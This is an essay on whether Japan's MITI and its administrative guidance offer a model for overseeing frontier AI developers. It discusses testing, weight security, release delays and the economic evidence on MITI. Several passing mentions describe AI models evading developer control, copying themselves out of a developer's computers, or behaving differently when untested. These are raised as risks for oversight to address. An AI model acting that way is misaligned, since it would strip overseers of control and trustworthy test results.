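# Japan's MITI as a model for government oversight of frontier AI developers: what transfers and what does not

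## MITI, frontier AI developers and the argument from one to the other

The Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) oversaw Japan's manufacturing, energy and foreign trade from May 1949 until January 2001, when the government merged it into the new Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI). It was strongest in the 1950s and 1960s, when its officials influenced which industries private companies entered, which foreign technology they bought and how much they invested in new factories and equipment. Officials often made requests and seldom gave orders, and companies that complied found it easier to get loans, tax relief and permits.

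Governments are dealing with a small group of companies whose AI systems improve from month to month and whose own executives speak of serious risks. US officials have so far obtained most of what they have from these companies through voluntary agreements rather than law. MITI is a natural place to look for lessons because it influenced large firms without commanding them. Whether those lessons apply to AI depends on what MITI did, why firms listened, and how similar restraining a dangerous technology is to building up a car industry.

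### The ministry

*MITI and the Japanese Miracle* (Johnson, 1982), a history of the ministry by an American political scientist, starts with the Ministry of Commerce and Industry, founded in 1925. That ministry became the Ministry of Munitions in 1943, took back its old name in 1945 and was reorganized as MITI in 1949. Most of the staff carried over. Until 1976, every MITI vice-minister, the ministry's highest career official, had experience of the munitions years.

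MITI's jurisdiction ranged from bicycle racing to electricity rates, but its main work was industrial policy, which meant deciding which industries Japan should have more of and helping them grow. After the war it promoted a shift from textiles to what the Japanese called heavy and chemical industries, such as steel, machinery, petrochemicals and cars, and later to computers and semiconductors. Johnson uses the term "developmental state" for a government that sets economic goals of this kind and steers private firms toward them.

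By Johnson's figures, Japan's gross national product rose from an index of 100 in 1951–53 to 248 ten years later and 664 in 1971–73, or about 10% a year for two decades. Manufacturing output rose even faster, from 100 to 1,350 over the same twenty years.

MITI officials could grant or withhold much that companies needed. Until 1964, a company that wanted to import a machine or pay for an American patent needed a share of the government's foreign currency budget, which MITI allocated. Until Japan opened up to foreign capital in the late 1960s and 1970s, all foreign technology entering the country needed the ministry's approval, and officials used this power to press foreign sellers for lower royalties. They could also arrange tax benefits, exemptions from import duty and cheap loans from government banks.

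MITI's best-known method was administrative guidance (*gyōsei shidō*), a request or piece of advice that the recipient had no legal duty to follow. According to Johnson, the government normally sent businesses signals rather than direct orders, and those that responded got easier access to capital, tax breaks and approval for their plans to import technology or form joint ventures. Johnson names Sony and Honda as big companies that did well without strong government ties, but says there are few others.

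### The developers and the work of overseeing them

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. In late 2026 there are only a few in the United States. On September 29, leaders of five of them and of the chipmaker Nvidia, which supplies the hardware, signed a voluntary safety accord with President Trump at the White House. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists the signatories: the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, the president of OpenAI, and Elon Musk for xAI, now part of SpaceX. Microsoft was not on the list but has a model-testing agreement with the government. China also has developers, among them DeepSeek and Z.ai, which publish the weights of leading models for anyone to download.

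Oversight here means government work to learn what these companies are building, judge its dangers and get them to change course where needed. It involves several tasks that require quite different things of a government.

Officials first need access to models before the public gets them. Developers hold systems that they have not released, so an agency that tests only products on sale is always behind their latest work. In the United States this job falls to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office that tests models under voluntary agreements. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) gives its budget as $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. By November 2026 the office had a new official name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), in keeping with the president's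 campaign to replace the term "AI", which Hendrix (2026) describes in *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?*

In May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements that let the office test their models before release. Anthropic and OpenAI already had such agreements, so the total rose to five companies, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, an announcement from NIST, the standards institute that houses the office, reports more than 40 completed evaluations, including some on models that had not yet been released.

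Evaluators then try to establish what a model could do if misused, such as breaking into a computer network or helping someone make a biological weapon. Developers often hand over versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST, because a model that refuses a dangerous request reveals little about whether it could have carried it out. There is disagreement about which dangers to test for. The office's mission statement, on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, has it concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal for federal legislation, would have companies also evaluate their models for loss of human control and for progress toward recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of AI.

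A third task is securing model weights, the numbers a model acquires in training. Anyone who copies them has the model, free of any conditions the developer placed on its use. OpenAI would require companies to protect unreleased weights against hackers and their own staff, and suggests a yearly audit by an independent third party to check that they do.

Officials also need to be told when something goes wrong. OpenAI would require companies to report dangerous behavior by deployed models and unauthorized access to sensitive weights. Congress has considered a similar duty. In the July 2026 text of *The Frontier Act* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office, the definition of a "critical safety incident" begins with unauthorized access, modification and exfiltration (removal of data). The bill also covers the risk of a model evading the control of its developer or user.

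The last and most disputed task is delaying or stopping a release. CAISI's published duties include evaluations, guidelines and voluntary agreements, but not the power to hold a model back. OpenAI's plan would require the most capable models to go through a CAISI evaluation before release, but CAISI could only recommend changes, not approve or block the release. If CAISI missed its deadline, the company could release the model without penalty. The White House finalized its own voluntary testing framework in August but had not published it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared the following month.

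Access, testing, security checks and incident reports mostly serve to inform the government. MITI's experience looks most relevant to a different task, getting a company to postpone a launch it has paid for. An official who asks a developer to wait six weeks, when no statute requires the delay, is practicing administrative guidance even if nobody involved calls it that.

### The argument

Speed is one reason to want a body that works this way. Z.ai released its GLM-5.2 model on June 16, 2026 and GLM-5.3 on August 14, 59 days later. The Frontier Act, whose text dates from July, between those releases, had been revised but not passed by early December. Guidance without legal force can be slow too. NIST is taking comments until February 22, 2027 on a draft about how to measure "uplift", roughly the extra ability a person gains from using a model. A statute also has to define in advance which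 models it covers and which capabilities count as dangerous, and those definitions may become outdated. An official can make a request without such definitions, within days of a model finishing training, and can make a different one the next month.

The number of firms also matters, because a government can deal individually with five or six developers. It can talk to each one, learn how it works and tailor its requests. It can't do that with every restaurant, so it has to write rules to make restaurants safer. Frequent contact might also bring out information that a formal reporting duty would miss, because the people who understand an unreleased model best all work for the company that made it.

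Such conversations need officials who can follow them, and there is some demand for an expert body. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards organization to test frontier models across the industry. Siegler (2026) reports in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* that other AI leaders have endorsed the idea. CAISI is currently a weak base for such an organization. According to ABC News, it had no permanent leader in November, after one director lost the job within days of being hired and the next resigned after a few months.

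Put as a chain of reasoning, the case for giving AI developers something like a MITI has four premises:

1. MITI steered private firms mainly by request.
2. The steering worked.
3. It worked because of features that another government can build, and not because of its time and place.
4. Restraining a dangerous technology is enough like promoting a wanted one.

Therefore a similar body could oversee frontier AI developers.

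The first premise depends heavily on the word "mainly". The officials who made the requests also allocated foreign currency and approved technology imports. One can read the requests as the main way the system worked, with the formal powers secondary, or as polite threats to use those powers. A government that copied the requests alone would be copying the main mechanism on the first reading, but on the second it would be leaving out the powers behind the threats.

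The second premise combines two separate claims, that companies did things they would not otherwise have done and that Japan was better off as a result. Johnson compares an industry's actual "policy-on" course with the imaginary "policy-off" course it would have taken if left alone, and he concedes that he cannot prove any particular industry would have failed to grow without the government. The first claim matters more for AI oversight, because MITI could have known how to get firms to cooperate even if it backed the wrong industries. The economy could also have boomed while companies largely ignored the ministry, in which case the growth figures would not help an overseer.

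As for the third premise, MITI's able recruits, constant contact with companies and control over something the companies needed look reproducible. Other parts of its situation do not, such as Japan's shortage of foreign currency and broad agreement on catching up with the West. Johnson did not recommend Japan's institutions to other countries, and he thought the ministry's history should give pause to anyone who expected to install its policies easily elsewhere. His example was an American employer who copies Japan's "lifetime" employment without the subcontractors and early retirement that made it affordable, and soon goes bankrupt. The third premise requires MITI's useful features to depend less on their surroundings than lifetime employment did.

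The fourth premise is the one that AI adds. MITI usually asked companies to do more of something they stood to profit from, and helped them pay for it. An AI overseer would sometimes ask a company to do less, such as holding back a finished model while a rival ships, or to spend money on security that customers never see. A company that refused MITI's usual kind of request gave up a benefit, whereas one that refuses to delay a model or spend more on security may gain an advantage. But MITI also tried to coordinate how much new plant the companies in an industry built, which could mean asking some of them to wait. Johnson counts this among the most important forms of MITI's guidance, and it is a closer match for a delayed AI release than anything the ministry did to get an industry started.

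## Developmental states and regulatory states

Whether an agency like MITI is suited to holding back an AI model depends partly on what makes a state developmental. Johnson points out that all governments intervene in their economies, for reasons that include national security, industrial safety and consumer protection, so intervention alone is not enough. He distinguishes governments by how and why they intervene.

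A regulatory state, as Johnson defines it, sets the rules of economic competition and leaves the result to firms. The US government had many antitrust regulations about the size of companies, but it took no view on which industries the country ought to have and which it no longer needed. A developmental state sets goals for which industries the country should have, and it gives such substantive goals priority over procedure. Johnson also calls regulatory states "market-rational" and developmental states "plan-rational".

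Johnson traces the difference between developmental and regulatory states to when they industrialized. In the first countries to industrialize, governments had little to do with the new industries and added rules on competition and consumer protection toward the end of the nineteenth century. In countries that started later, governments led industrialization themselves. Japan's leaders pursued a "rich country, strong military" after 1868, war production in the 1930s and 1940s, and high-speed growth from about 1955. Neither type was ever pure, and by the 1970s Johnson saw Japan becoming somewhat more regulatory, while the United States showed early signs of an industrial policy.

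### The four elements

Johnson built his model in hindsight, since MITI had no theory of industrial policy before the 1960s. The model has four elements, and Yang quotes Johnson at length on most of them in *Japanese Political Economy and Industrial Policy*, a set of annotated excerpts from Johnson's book.

The model starts with a small, inexpensive bureaucracy that recruits the best managers in the country. Some are engineers and technicians, but most are generalists educated in law and economics, who change posts often and retire by 55. They choose which industries to develop, look for the best way to develop them quickly, and supervise competition among their firms. Yang is less convinced by the preference for law and economics over technical skill, and AI makes that objection stronger, because an official who can't tell a serious test failure from a badly designed test has to rely on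 the company's judgment.

Such officials need a political system that leaves them room to act. Legislators and judges serve as a "safety valve" when officials go too far, but their more important job is to keep interest groups from distorting policy. Yang quotes the formula "the politicians reign and the bureaucrats rule". The same passage compares this arrangement to the U.S. Congress's relationship with the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and with the postwar nuclear submarine program.

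The third element is intervention that works with the market. Firms keep their owners and continue to compete, while officials change which choices are profitable. According to a passage in Yang's excerpts, administrative guidance is perhaps the most important method of this kind because it lets officials handle a complicated case without first finding or passing a law that covers it, but officials can abuse unsupervised authority. MITI and its predecessors took a long time to find such methods. Johnson calls their record "distinctly checkered", with heavy state control from about 1935 to 1955.

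Finally, there is a pilot agency, the one ministry that leads. MITI made industrial policy and had enough powers in one place to carry it out, though Johnson cautions that it was not the only important influence on the economy. According to Johnson, this concentration of powers was an unintended result of struggles between ministries, some of which MITI "won" by losing. A government that wants a pilot agency for AI would have to assemble one on purpose. An office that tests models, however well, but has no say over chips, electricity or government contracts would not be a pilot agency.

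Johnson thought the American equivalent of MITI was the Department of Defense, because it shared MITI's strategic, goal-oriented outlook. Most people would probably look first to the Department of Commerce, which houses the office that now tests AI models. Like the Manhattan Project and the submarines, the Department of Defense is a military example, in which the government wants the product for itself. Its purchases give it a lot of influence over its suppliers, and an AI agency that bought models on a large scale would have similar influence. But that agency would not be a neutral judge of whether powerful models should exist. Johnson also doubted, in a passage Yang quotes, that the United States could ever free a body like MITI from the constraints of Congress, the courts and special interests.

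### What a developmental state is not

The developmental state plans, but it differs from a Soviet command economy. Johnson calls the Soviet system "plan ideological" because it treated state ownership and planning as values in themselves, regardless of any evidence of inefficiency. Japanese officials treated planning as a means and could drop what failed. In *Developmental States*, a review of the literature that followed Johnson, Haggard presents Johnson's central claim as being that Japan's industrial policy differed from both state socialism and the Anglo-Saxon regulatory state. In a command economy for AI, officials would tell each developer what to train and how many chips to use.

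It does not require nationalization either. Japan's government ran industrial enterprises for about fifteen years after 1868, which led to corruption, bureaucracy and ineffective monopolies. It then turned to private firms that adopted new technology quickly and shared its aims. A government that took over the AI developers and ran them as one project would return to the arrangement Japan gave up in the 1880s. Johnson's mention of the Manhattan Project doesn't count against this, because his comparison is about how much room legislators gave officials, not who should own the factories.

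The Japanese government worked with several of the family-owned industrial groups known as *zaibatsu* rather than backing a single national champion, and Johnson thinks the most important result may have been some needed competition. Competition would also help an AI overseer, because officials who deal with five developers can compare their safeguards and ask why one company considers something impossible when another already does it. If the government favors one developer, officials lose that comparison and may also find that they can't let that company fail.

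Cheang argues, in a reply to a critic, that subsidies and trade protection do not make a state developmental. He uses the term for a specific type of bureaucracy, its way of dealing with private firms, and the social beliefs that make that relationship legitimate. Public money for data centers is therefore weak evidence that a country has anything like MITI.

### The trade-offs

Johnson admired what Japan had achieved but said its system did some things badly. It put effectiveness, or reaching the goal, ahead of efficiency. The Japanese tolerated "wildly inefficient" farms partly because they reduced the need to import food. An agency overseeing AI with the same outlook would accept delaying some harmless models if that helped it catch dangerous ones, and companies would complain about the waste with some justification.

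A more serious weakness is that officials with one overriding goal are slow to notice harms outside it. Johnson compares them to a general, who is judged mainly on whether he wins and much less on how economically he does it. Japan kept pushing for growth long after severe pollution was common knowledge. Johnson thought, however, that once officials made pollution a priority, they dealt with it more effectively than the Americans did.

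Late but forceful correction can work when damage builds up over years and is partly reversible. It helps much less once a developer has published the weights of a model that helps people make weapons, because nobody can recall the copies. An agency whose goal was national leadership in AI might well overlook that danger until too late. An agency devoted to preventing catastrophes would overlook other harms, such as patients waiting longer for a drug because researchers could not use a better model.

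A developmental state also depends on wide agreement about its goal. Without that agreement, it drifts, fails to deal with basic problems and can't assign responsibility for failures. Johnson saw this in Japan after the "Nixon shocks" of 1971, a series of abrupt changes in American policy, and again after the oil shock of 1973.

Japan set its goals by comparing itself with richer economies, so officials could see what success looked like and measure how far away it was. AI safety has no such benchmark, because no country has yet made highly capable AI safe. Almost everyone wants to avoid catastrophe, but they may disagree about how much risk is acceptable. The US testing office and OpenAI already name different dangers to test for.

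Johnson held that developmental states are better at routine problems and regulatory states at critical ones, because rules, procedures and clear executive responsibility help people act when a problem is unfamiliar or of unknown size. This is surprising, since discretion seems most useful in an emergency and he praised guidance for its flexibility. The two views are consistent if flexibility helps with hard cases under an agreed goal, while a crisis puts the goal in doubt and leaves it unclear who may decide. His evidence is limited, though, because the shocks of 1971 and 1973 broke the national consensus as well as creating emergencies, and the two effects are hard to separate.

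The distinction is still useful for AI. Testing each new model or passing one company's security fix to the others becomes routine after the first few times, and officials could do much of it by request. But in an emergency, such as the discovery that a model has copied itself out of its developer's computers, someone would need a known power to order a shutdown that day, and the company would need to know who that was.

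The two kinds of state also differ in where policy changes show up. In a regulatory state they produce public fights over legislation, whereas in Japan the turn from protectionism to freer trade showed most clearly in a struggle within MITI between its "domestic faction" and its "international faction". Johnson says Americans sometimes misread Japanese policy because they listened too much to politicians. An AI agency that relied on guidance could likewise shift from favoring caution to favoring speed through a few appointments, with no vote and no published rule for outsiders to contest.

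### Is restraint a goal or a rule?

A body that holds back models until safeguards exist has features of both developmental and regulatory states. It is developmental by Johnson's definition because it pursues a substantive goal, which is to have protections against misuse in place before certain capabilities arrive. It also spends much of its time telling companies what they may not do yet, which most people would call regulation.

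The definitions distinguish developmental from regulatory states by their focus on goals or rules, so a developmental state does not have to approve everything firms propose. Johnson notes that MITI's "industrial rationalization", the improvement of how individual firms operated, could occasionally mean abolishing a firm. Restraint can therefore be part of a developmental policy, depending on what officials do after they refuse a proposal.

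Suppose a statute lets a company release a model once it has passed a fixed list of tests. The agency checks the results against the list, and if the model fails, the agency does nothing more until the company applies again. This is regulation, even though its purpose is safety. A developmental agency would have a view about which safeguards the whole industry should have and by what date, so it would start working on the problem when a model failed.

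One of MITI's methods was rationalization. In a description that Johnson cites, the state finds out which practices bring individual firms the greatest benefit at the least cost, then gets every firm in the industry to adopt them. Officials overseeing AI could likewise identify the best available defense against weapons misuse and get every developer to adopt it. MITI also believed that established companies protect what they have, and it saw creating powerful interests in favor of new industries as one of its main duties. An AI agency might similarly help security and testing firms grow until they had the size and the motive to lobby for higher standards.

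The fourth premise, that restraining an industry is enough like promoting it, seems fairly plausible when the task is to get safeguards built, because officials can pay developers to produce more of them. The premise is harder to defend when the task is to get developers to delay their work.

### Three mandates

Suppose a developer has finished a model that it expects to be very profitable. In a government test, experts get past its safeguards in an afternoon and obtain usable help with a biological weapon. The company says a proper fix will take two months, but a rival plans to release a similar model in one. How officials respond depends on their goal.

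If the officials' mandate is the fastest possible progress, they will still take the result into account, since a disaster could turn the public against AI and slow progress. But they are judged on every week of delay, and on harm to the public only if it affects the pace. They would probably accept a quick patch and let the company finish the repair after release. If profitable models kept failing the test, the officials would have a reason to look for faults in it. The company would cooperate gladly, because the agency would be asking for roughly what the company already planned to do. This agency most resembles the MITI of the high-growth years, and it would provide very little oversight.

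Officials whose only mandate is to prevent a catastrophe would hold the model back. They would also tend to hold back models that failed narrowly or gave ambiguous results, because critics would blame them for a disaster but seldom for delaying a benefit. Taken literally, the mandate would forbid every release, since no test can show that the chance of catastrophe is zero. Officials would therefore have to decide how much risk to accept, even though they would claim to accept none.

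The company would learn that anything it told officials could only lengthen the wait, so it would have good reason to tell them less. Despite the substantive goal, this is close to an ordinary regulator's relationship with the firms it licenses. The relationship would become more like MITI's if officials also worked on the fix, for example by lending experts or arranging access to a better safeguard at another company, cutting the wait from two months to three weeks.

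Officials with a mandate for both speed and safety would bargain. They might let a few vetted hospitals and laboratories use the model during the repair, offer technical help, and ask the rival to take the same test before its own launch. This would probably get more from both companies than a flat refusal. It is also closest to how MITI dealt with firms.

A mandate to be fast and safe does not specify how many weeks of delay a given reduction in risk is worth, so someone has to set that rate. In Japan, the ministry largely set it. Johnson quotes a definition of industrial policy that refers to the national interest as the term "is understood by MITI officials". An AI agency that set the rate case by case would hear a great deal from companies about lost revenue, which they can document precisely, and much less from the people a catastrophe might kill, who don't know who they are. Over time,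 the agency would probably accept more risk to avoid the same delay. This danger is familiar from Japan's handling of pollution and nuclear power.

Legislators could limit the drift by ranking the two goals. A model that fails the test would not be released, however much it might earn, and officials would have a duty to help the company pass as soon as possible. In the example, officials could bargain over who supplies the fix and which outside experts check it, but they could not waive the test so that the company could launch before its rival. Their refusal would be regulatory because it would rest on a rule, and they would use MITI's methods for everything that shortens the wait.

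## What MITI's promotion of industry achieved

The case for an AI version of MITI also depends on the ministry's steering having worked. Growth of 10% a year does not prove that it did. Researchers have argued for more than forty years over how much MITI contributed, and some doubt that it steered much at all.

### The case that policy raised investment

Johnson was replying to economists who thought private companies in fairly free markets explained most of Japan's growth. One of them, Hugh Patrick, thought others had often exaggerated the government's role, but he conceded that more labor, more capital and better use of both left more than 40% of output growth unexplained. Johnson proposed testing something narrower, whether industrial policy changed how much companies invested in strategic industries such as petrochemicals and cars.

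He describes several ways it could have done so. Import quotas and tariffs held back foreign products while domestic factories were still small. Tax measures and consumer credit helped people buy the new goods. Loans from government banks and government-guaranteed loans from private banks let companies borrow more than they otherwise could, so they could build bigger plants and lower their unit costs. Faster tax write-offs made new machinery cheaper.

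Credit mattered a great deal because Japanese companies had little capital of their own. By Johnson's figures, their own capital fell from about 66% of the total before the war to about 16% in 1972. They borrowed the rest largely from city banks, which depended on the Bank of Japan. GAO (1982), a report by the US Congress's audit office, describes how the government channeled post office savings to the Japan Development Bank and similar lenders. When these lenders made loans to an industry, private banks took that as a signal and lent to it too.

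Between the early 1950s and the early 1960s, textiles fell from about 30% of Japan's exports to 8%, while machinery rose from 14% to 39%. Johnson reports that virtually all Japanese analysts, including some deeply hostile to MITI, believed the government had caused the move into heavy and chemical industries.

He also cites a comparison with France, Germany and Italy, which shared some or all of Japan's early advantages, such as flexible labor and the chance to rebuild with the newest techniques. Their governments intervened and protected industry much less. The comparison is suggestive, but Japan differed from those countries in many other ways. Tyabji (1984), in *Japanese Miracle*, a review of Johnson's book, makes a comparison with India that points the other way. India had similar laws controlling industrial development, share issues, foreign currency and imports, yet its industry grew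 slowly. A government that copied MITI's powers could easily get slow growth too.

### Support for slow-growing industries

The best-known statistical challenge is Beason and Weinstein's *Growth, Economies of Scale, and Targeting in Japan (1955-1990)* (1993; journal version 1996). They found that a disproportionate amount of support went to slow-growing sectors and to sectors with decreasing returns to scale, where doubling the inputs yields less than double the output. They found no evidence that the support raised productivity.

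Pinkovskiy (2008), in *Growth, Productivity, and Policy Instruments During the Lost Decade*, a student's replication with data from the 1990s, describes the original researchers' method. They looked at cheap loans from the Japan Development Bank, tax relief, subsidies and trade protection. They measured how much better or worse than average each sector was treated, because labor and capital move toward industries that do better than others. They then checked whether favorable treatment went with higher productivity growth one and five years later. To check that no single industry was responsible for the result, they repeated the calculation, leaving out one sector at a time.

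The biggest beneficiaries were often industries with political influence, such as textiles and processed food, which gained a lot from trade protection. Pinkovskiy found no robust link between support and growth in the 1990s either. In one version of the calculation, which left out mining, tax relief was associated with higher productivity, but he suspected a flaw in the data because the tax figures combined several kinds of machinery makers that had performed very differently.

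Lawrence and Weinstein (1999), in *Trade and Growth*, reached a similar conclusion about subsidies and most other industrial policies, except selective corporate tax rates. They also found that lower tariffs and more imports would have helped Japanese productivity between 1964 and 1973, mostly because foreign competition pushed companies to improve. This challenges Johnson's account, which counted protection among the main tools of high-speed growth.

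But according to Pinkovskiy, Beason and Weinstein also found that labor and capital flowed toward the industries the government favored. If so, policy changed what companies did, even if it often sent resources to the wrong place. That is somewhat encouraging for an overseer, but the study measured only money and protection, so it provides no evidence that companies would have responded to a request alone.

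### The claim that MITI had little power

Miwa and Ramseyer (2002) go further than the other critics, arguing in *Capitalist Politicians, Socialist Bureaucrats?* that the government "never tried" to direct the economy. Japanese voters repeatedly chose a pro-business party over socialists and communists, and the politicians they elected seldom gave officials the means to change what companies produced or where they invested.

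They assume that few companies will follow an unprofitable instruction unless officials can offer a large enough reward or impose a large enough penalty, and they find that MITI had few rewards to offer. From 1961 to 1970, over a third of the Japan Development Bank's lending went to ocean shipping, and nearly half of the Export-Import Bank's went to shipbuilders preparing vessels for export. They argue that private banks lent at market rates and judged risks for themselves, so MITI had no scarce credit to ration.

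Even a subsidy for a particular purpose may change nothing, because a company that was going to build a ship anyway can take the cheap loan and spend its own money on something else. MITI had no statutory basis for punishing uncooperative companies in most of its industries. Miwa and Ramseyer also argue that MITI lost a famous 1965 dispute with a steelmaker, which is usually described as a victory for the ministry.

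Sanko Steamship announced in the mid-1950s that it would no longer take government loans, because they came with conditions it did not want. It raised money privately and grew faster than any other firm in the industry, and its market value rose from 3.6 billion yen in 1964 to 514 billion in 1973. An offer of cheap public loans would similarly give officials little hold over an AI developer that can raise all the money it needs from private investors.

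The lending figures are good evidence that the development bank had little direct influence on most manufacturers. They damage Johnson's argument less than they seem to, because he thought MITI's decisive tool was control of foreign currency, not loans. The argument from elections is weaker, because people who vote against socialism may still want their government to protect domestic companies, and those companies may ask for that protection.

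Miwa and Ramseyer's account is also hard to reconcile with Beason and Weinstein's finding that resources moved toward favored industries. The critics agree that MITI deserves little credit for growth, but they disagree about whether it changed companies' behavior.

### Why the correlations are hard to read

In *The New Economics of Industrial Policy*, a review of recent research, Juhász, Lane and Rodrik (2024) list Beason and Weinstein's study among several whose method they consider misleading. Governments do not hand out support at random. If they give the most to the industries with the most serious problems, those industries may grow slowly even if the support helps them.

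They make the point with a small model, in which an industry's growth is

g = (1 − θ(1 − s))A − φα(s)

Here A is how fast the industry would grow if its market worked perfectly. The size of the market failure, θ, runs from 0 to 1 and is larger when an investment is worth much more to society than to the company making it. The subsidy, s, also runs from 0 to 1 and offsets part of the failure. The last term is the cost of the subsidy, which rises faster and faster as the subsidy grows. φ is higher for a less capable government, so the same subsidy costs it more.

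As a made-up example, suppose A is 10% and the subsidy costs 5s². The subsidy that maximizes growth is then θ.

| | Mild market failure (θ = 0.2) | Severe market failure (θ = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Growth without a subsidy | 8% | 4% |
| Best subsidy | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Growth with the subsidy | 8.2% | 5.8% |

The more heavily subsidized industry received three times as much as the other, and the subsidy raised its growth by almost half, but it still grew more slowly. An economist who saw only the last two rows might therefore decide that the money was wasted. A government that rewarded its political friends would produce the same negative correlation between subsidy and growth, so the correlation can't distinguish a good policy from a corrupt one.

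Juhász and colleagues add that Japan deliberately spent a lot on declining industries, which would also make support appear linked to poor results. This weakens the case against MITI but does little to support the case for it. Aid to declining industries can ease a painful transition, but it can also be a favor to voters, as Beason and Weinstein suspected.

More recent studies have looked for cases where something outside the economy determined who got support. South Korea pushed into heavy and chemical industries because its leaders feared for the country's security and wanted to be able to make their own weapons. The chosen industries increased their output and productivity, and the industries that bought from them also benefited. Juhász and colleagues think this program was almost certainly exceptionally effective, and they mention a study of steel policies in many countries, which found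 that these policies hurt exports by steel-using industries in developing countries.

Evidence on Japan is also mixed. According to one estimate, Japan allocated its research spending across industries more efficiently than the United States did. But when the government offered tax breaks in the 1980s for high-tech factories outside the big cities, companies with several plants responded by adding far more jobs at their plants in other regions than at the ones the program covered.

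Japanese policy probably affected where companies invested, but its contribution to growth remains uncertain. None of this research provides much evidence about MITI's requests, because administrative guidance is among the hardest policies to quantify, as Juhász and colleagues point out. The studies mostly measure subsidies, loans, taxes and tariffs, the parts of the model that an AI overseer is least likely to copy.

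### MITI's judgment

Individual cases are better evidence of whether officials understood the industries they were guiding. Ōjimi Yoshihisa, a senior MITI official, listed steel, oil refining, petrochemicals, cars, aircraft, industrial machinery and electronics as the industries the ministry had decided to establish. Several became great successes. Shimamoto (2021), in *Unintended consequences of industrial policy*, examines three industries on the list and finds two failures.

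In 1959, the government helped set up a company to design and sell a passenger plane, the YS-11. Six manufacturers built the parts and charged their costs plus a profit, so they had little reason to save money or find out what airlines wanted. The sales department opened in 1963, after the plane's first flight, with ten employees. The company had lost 8.6 billion yen by the 1969 fiscal year and lost another 14.5 billion the following year. The manufacturers argued that the government should pay, since they had only followed instructions.

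In petrochemicals, MITI favored large companies so that they would build very large ethylene plants. Other companies found ways around the policy and built plants too, and the industry ended up with far too much capacity and a long recession. Johnson named petrochemicals as one of two industries for testing whether policy raised investment. Policy may well have done so there, but by then the industry did not need more investment.

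MITI's promotion of the computer industry went better, partly because the companies rejected the ministry's first ideas. MITI had wanted a single national company, then a few groups, but settled for cooperation on development and sales, with open competition in production. Shimamoto concludes that MITI's preference for a few big firms was rational, since it wanted economies of scale, but that this preference gave companies reasons to shift risks to the state or to evade the plan.

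Two of Japan's most famous companies had to overcome resistance from MITI. In 1953 the small firm that later became Sony agreed to license the transistor from the American company Western Electric, but MITI held up the foreign currency for months because it doubted that such a small company could use the technology. Sony brought out its first transistor radio in 1955. In the early 1960s MITI wanted to sort car makers into a few groups and keep newcomers out. Honda, then a motorcycle maker, rushed its first four-wheeled vehicles onto the market in 1963 before a law could exclude it. The bill, the Special Measures Law, would have given MITI stronger powers over such industries, but it never passed. Johnson reports that Amaya Naohiro, a MITI official, thought the bill's fatal flaw was that it made explicit what the ministry had long done implicitly.

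People usually tell these stories to show that officials are bad at picking winners, but they are also among the few cases in which MITI tried to hold a company back. MITI could delay Sony because Sony needed foreign currency, but it couldn't stop Honda without a new law. Honda's response is also a warning for AI policy, because a developer that expects a restriction has a reason to release its model before the restriction takes effect.

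### Catching up and working at the frontier

MITI's successes came mostly in industries that already existed elsewhere, which gave officials a known target. According to Johnson, Japan imported virtually all the technology for its basic and high-growth industries. Lawrence and Weinstein note that copying technology is easier than inventing it, so industries that are further behind can improve faster. Their calculations therefore account for how far each Japanese industry lagged its American counterpart.

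Two research projects illustrate the difference. From 1976 to 1980, Fujitsu, Hitachi, Mitsubishi Electric, NEC and Toshiba worked with government researchers on very-large-scale integration (VLSI), or putting many more components on a chip. They expected IBM to build computers with such chips and wanted to be ready. The project cost about 70 billion yen, and the government paid roughly 40% of it. The companies shared a laboratory for common problems, such as how to draw finer circuits, and did much of the remaining work in their own laboratories. By the mid-1980s Japanese companies led the world market for memory chips.

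The Fifth Generation project, from 1982 to 1992, was meant to put Japan ahead in AI. The government spent about 54 billion yen, and electronics companies lent researchers to a new central institute. The researchers designed computers in which many processors worked in parallel to draw logical conclusions from facts and rules. The prototypes worked, but there was little commercial demand for them. Ordinary computers had become faster and cheaper, and AI later advanced mainly through neural networks, which learn from examples.

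The target explains only part of the difference. The VLSI companies had invested their own money and already sold products that needed better chips, whereas the Fifth Generation researchers had to create a market. Miwa and Ramseyer point out that MITI rarely organized joint research before the mid-1970s, so such projects can't explain Japan's economic miracle.

Governments can succeed at the technological frontier. Juhász and colleagues describe the US research effort in the Second World War, which backed radar and mass-produced penicillin, and the Apollo program, during which NASA received 0.7% of GDP in the mid-1960s. Both had lasting effects on local innovation or industry. But the money went largely to places already strong, and the long-run effects of the wartime research came entirely from the 5% of local clusters that were most innovative before the war. The government also knew what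 it wanted to achieve, even when nobody had done it before, and was often the customer.

Some AI oversight is more like catching up than working at the frontier. For example, an agency that wants developers to protect model weights can start from how banks and militaries already guard secrets. Other oversight is frontier work, such as deciding whether a new kind of model would behave differently when nobody is testing it. MITI's record gives little reason to expect able generalists to do this well, and the Fifth Generation project shows that experts can agree on a direction and still be wrong.

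### From growth to safety

Even if MITI caused most of Japan's growth, that would not show that a similar ministry could make companies safe. An industrial policy can succeed while many of its projects fail. Juhász and colleagues argue that officials don't need to pick winners consistently as long as they can stop supporting losers. They give the example of Fundación Chile, where four successful projects, including salmon farming, reportedly paid for all its other ventures. In the United States, the government lost money on a loan guarantee to the solar company Solyndra, but a similar guarantee helped save Tesla.

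In safety oversight, by contrast, good decisions don't make up for a catastrophic mistake. If an agency reviews ten models and makes the right decision on nine, but someone uses the tenth to help start an epidemic, the agency can't limit the damage by withdrawing its support. An AI overseer would therefore need to be much more reliable than MITI was, or have some way of containing its mistakes.

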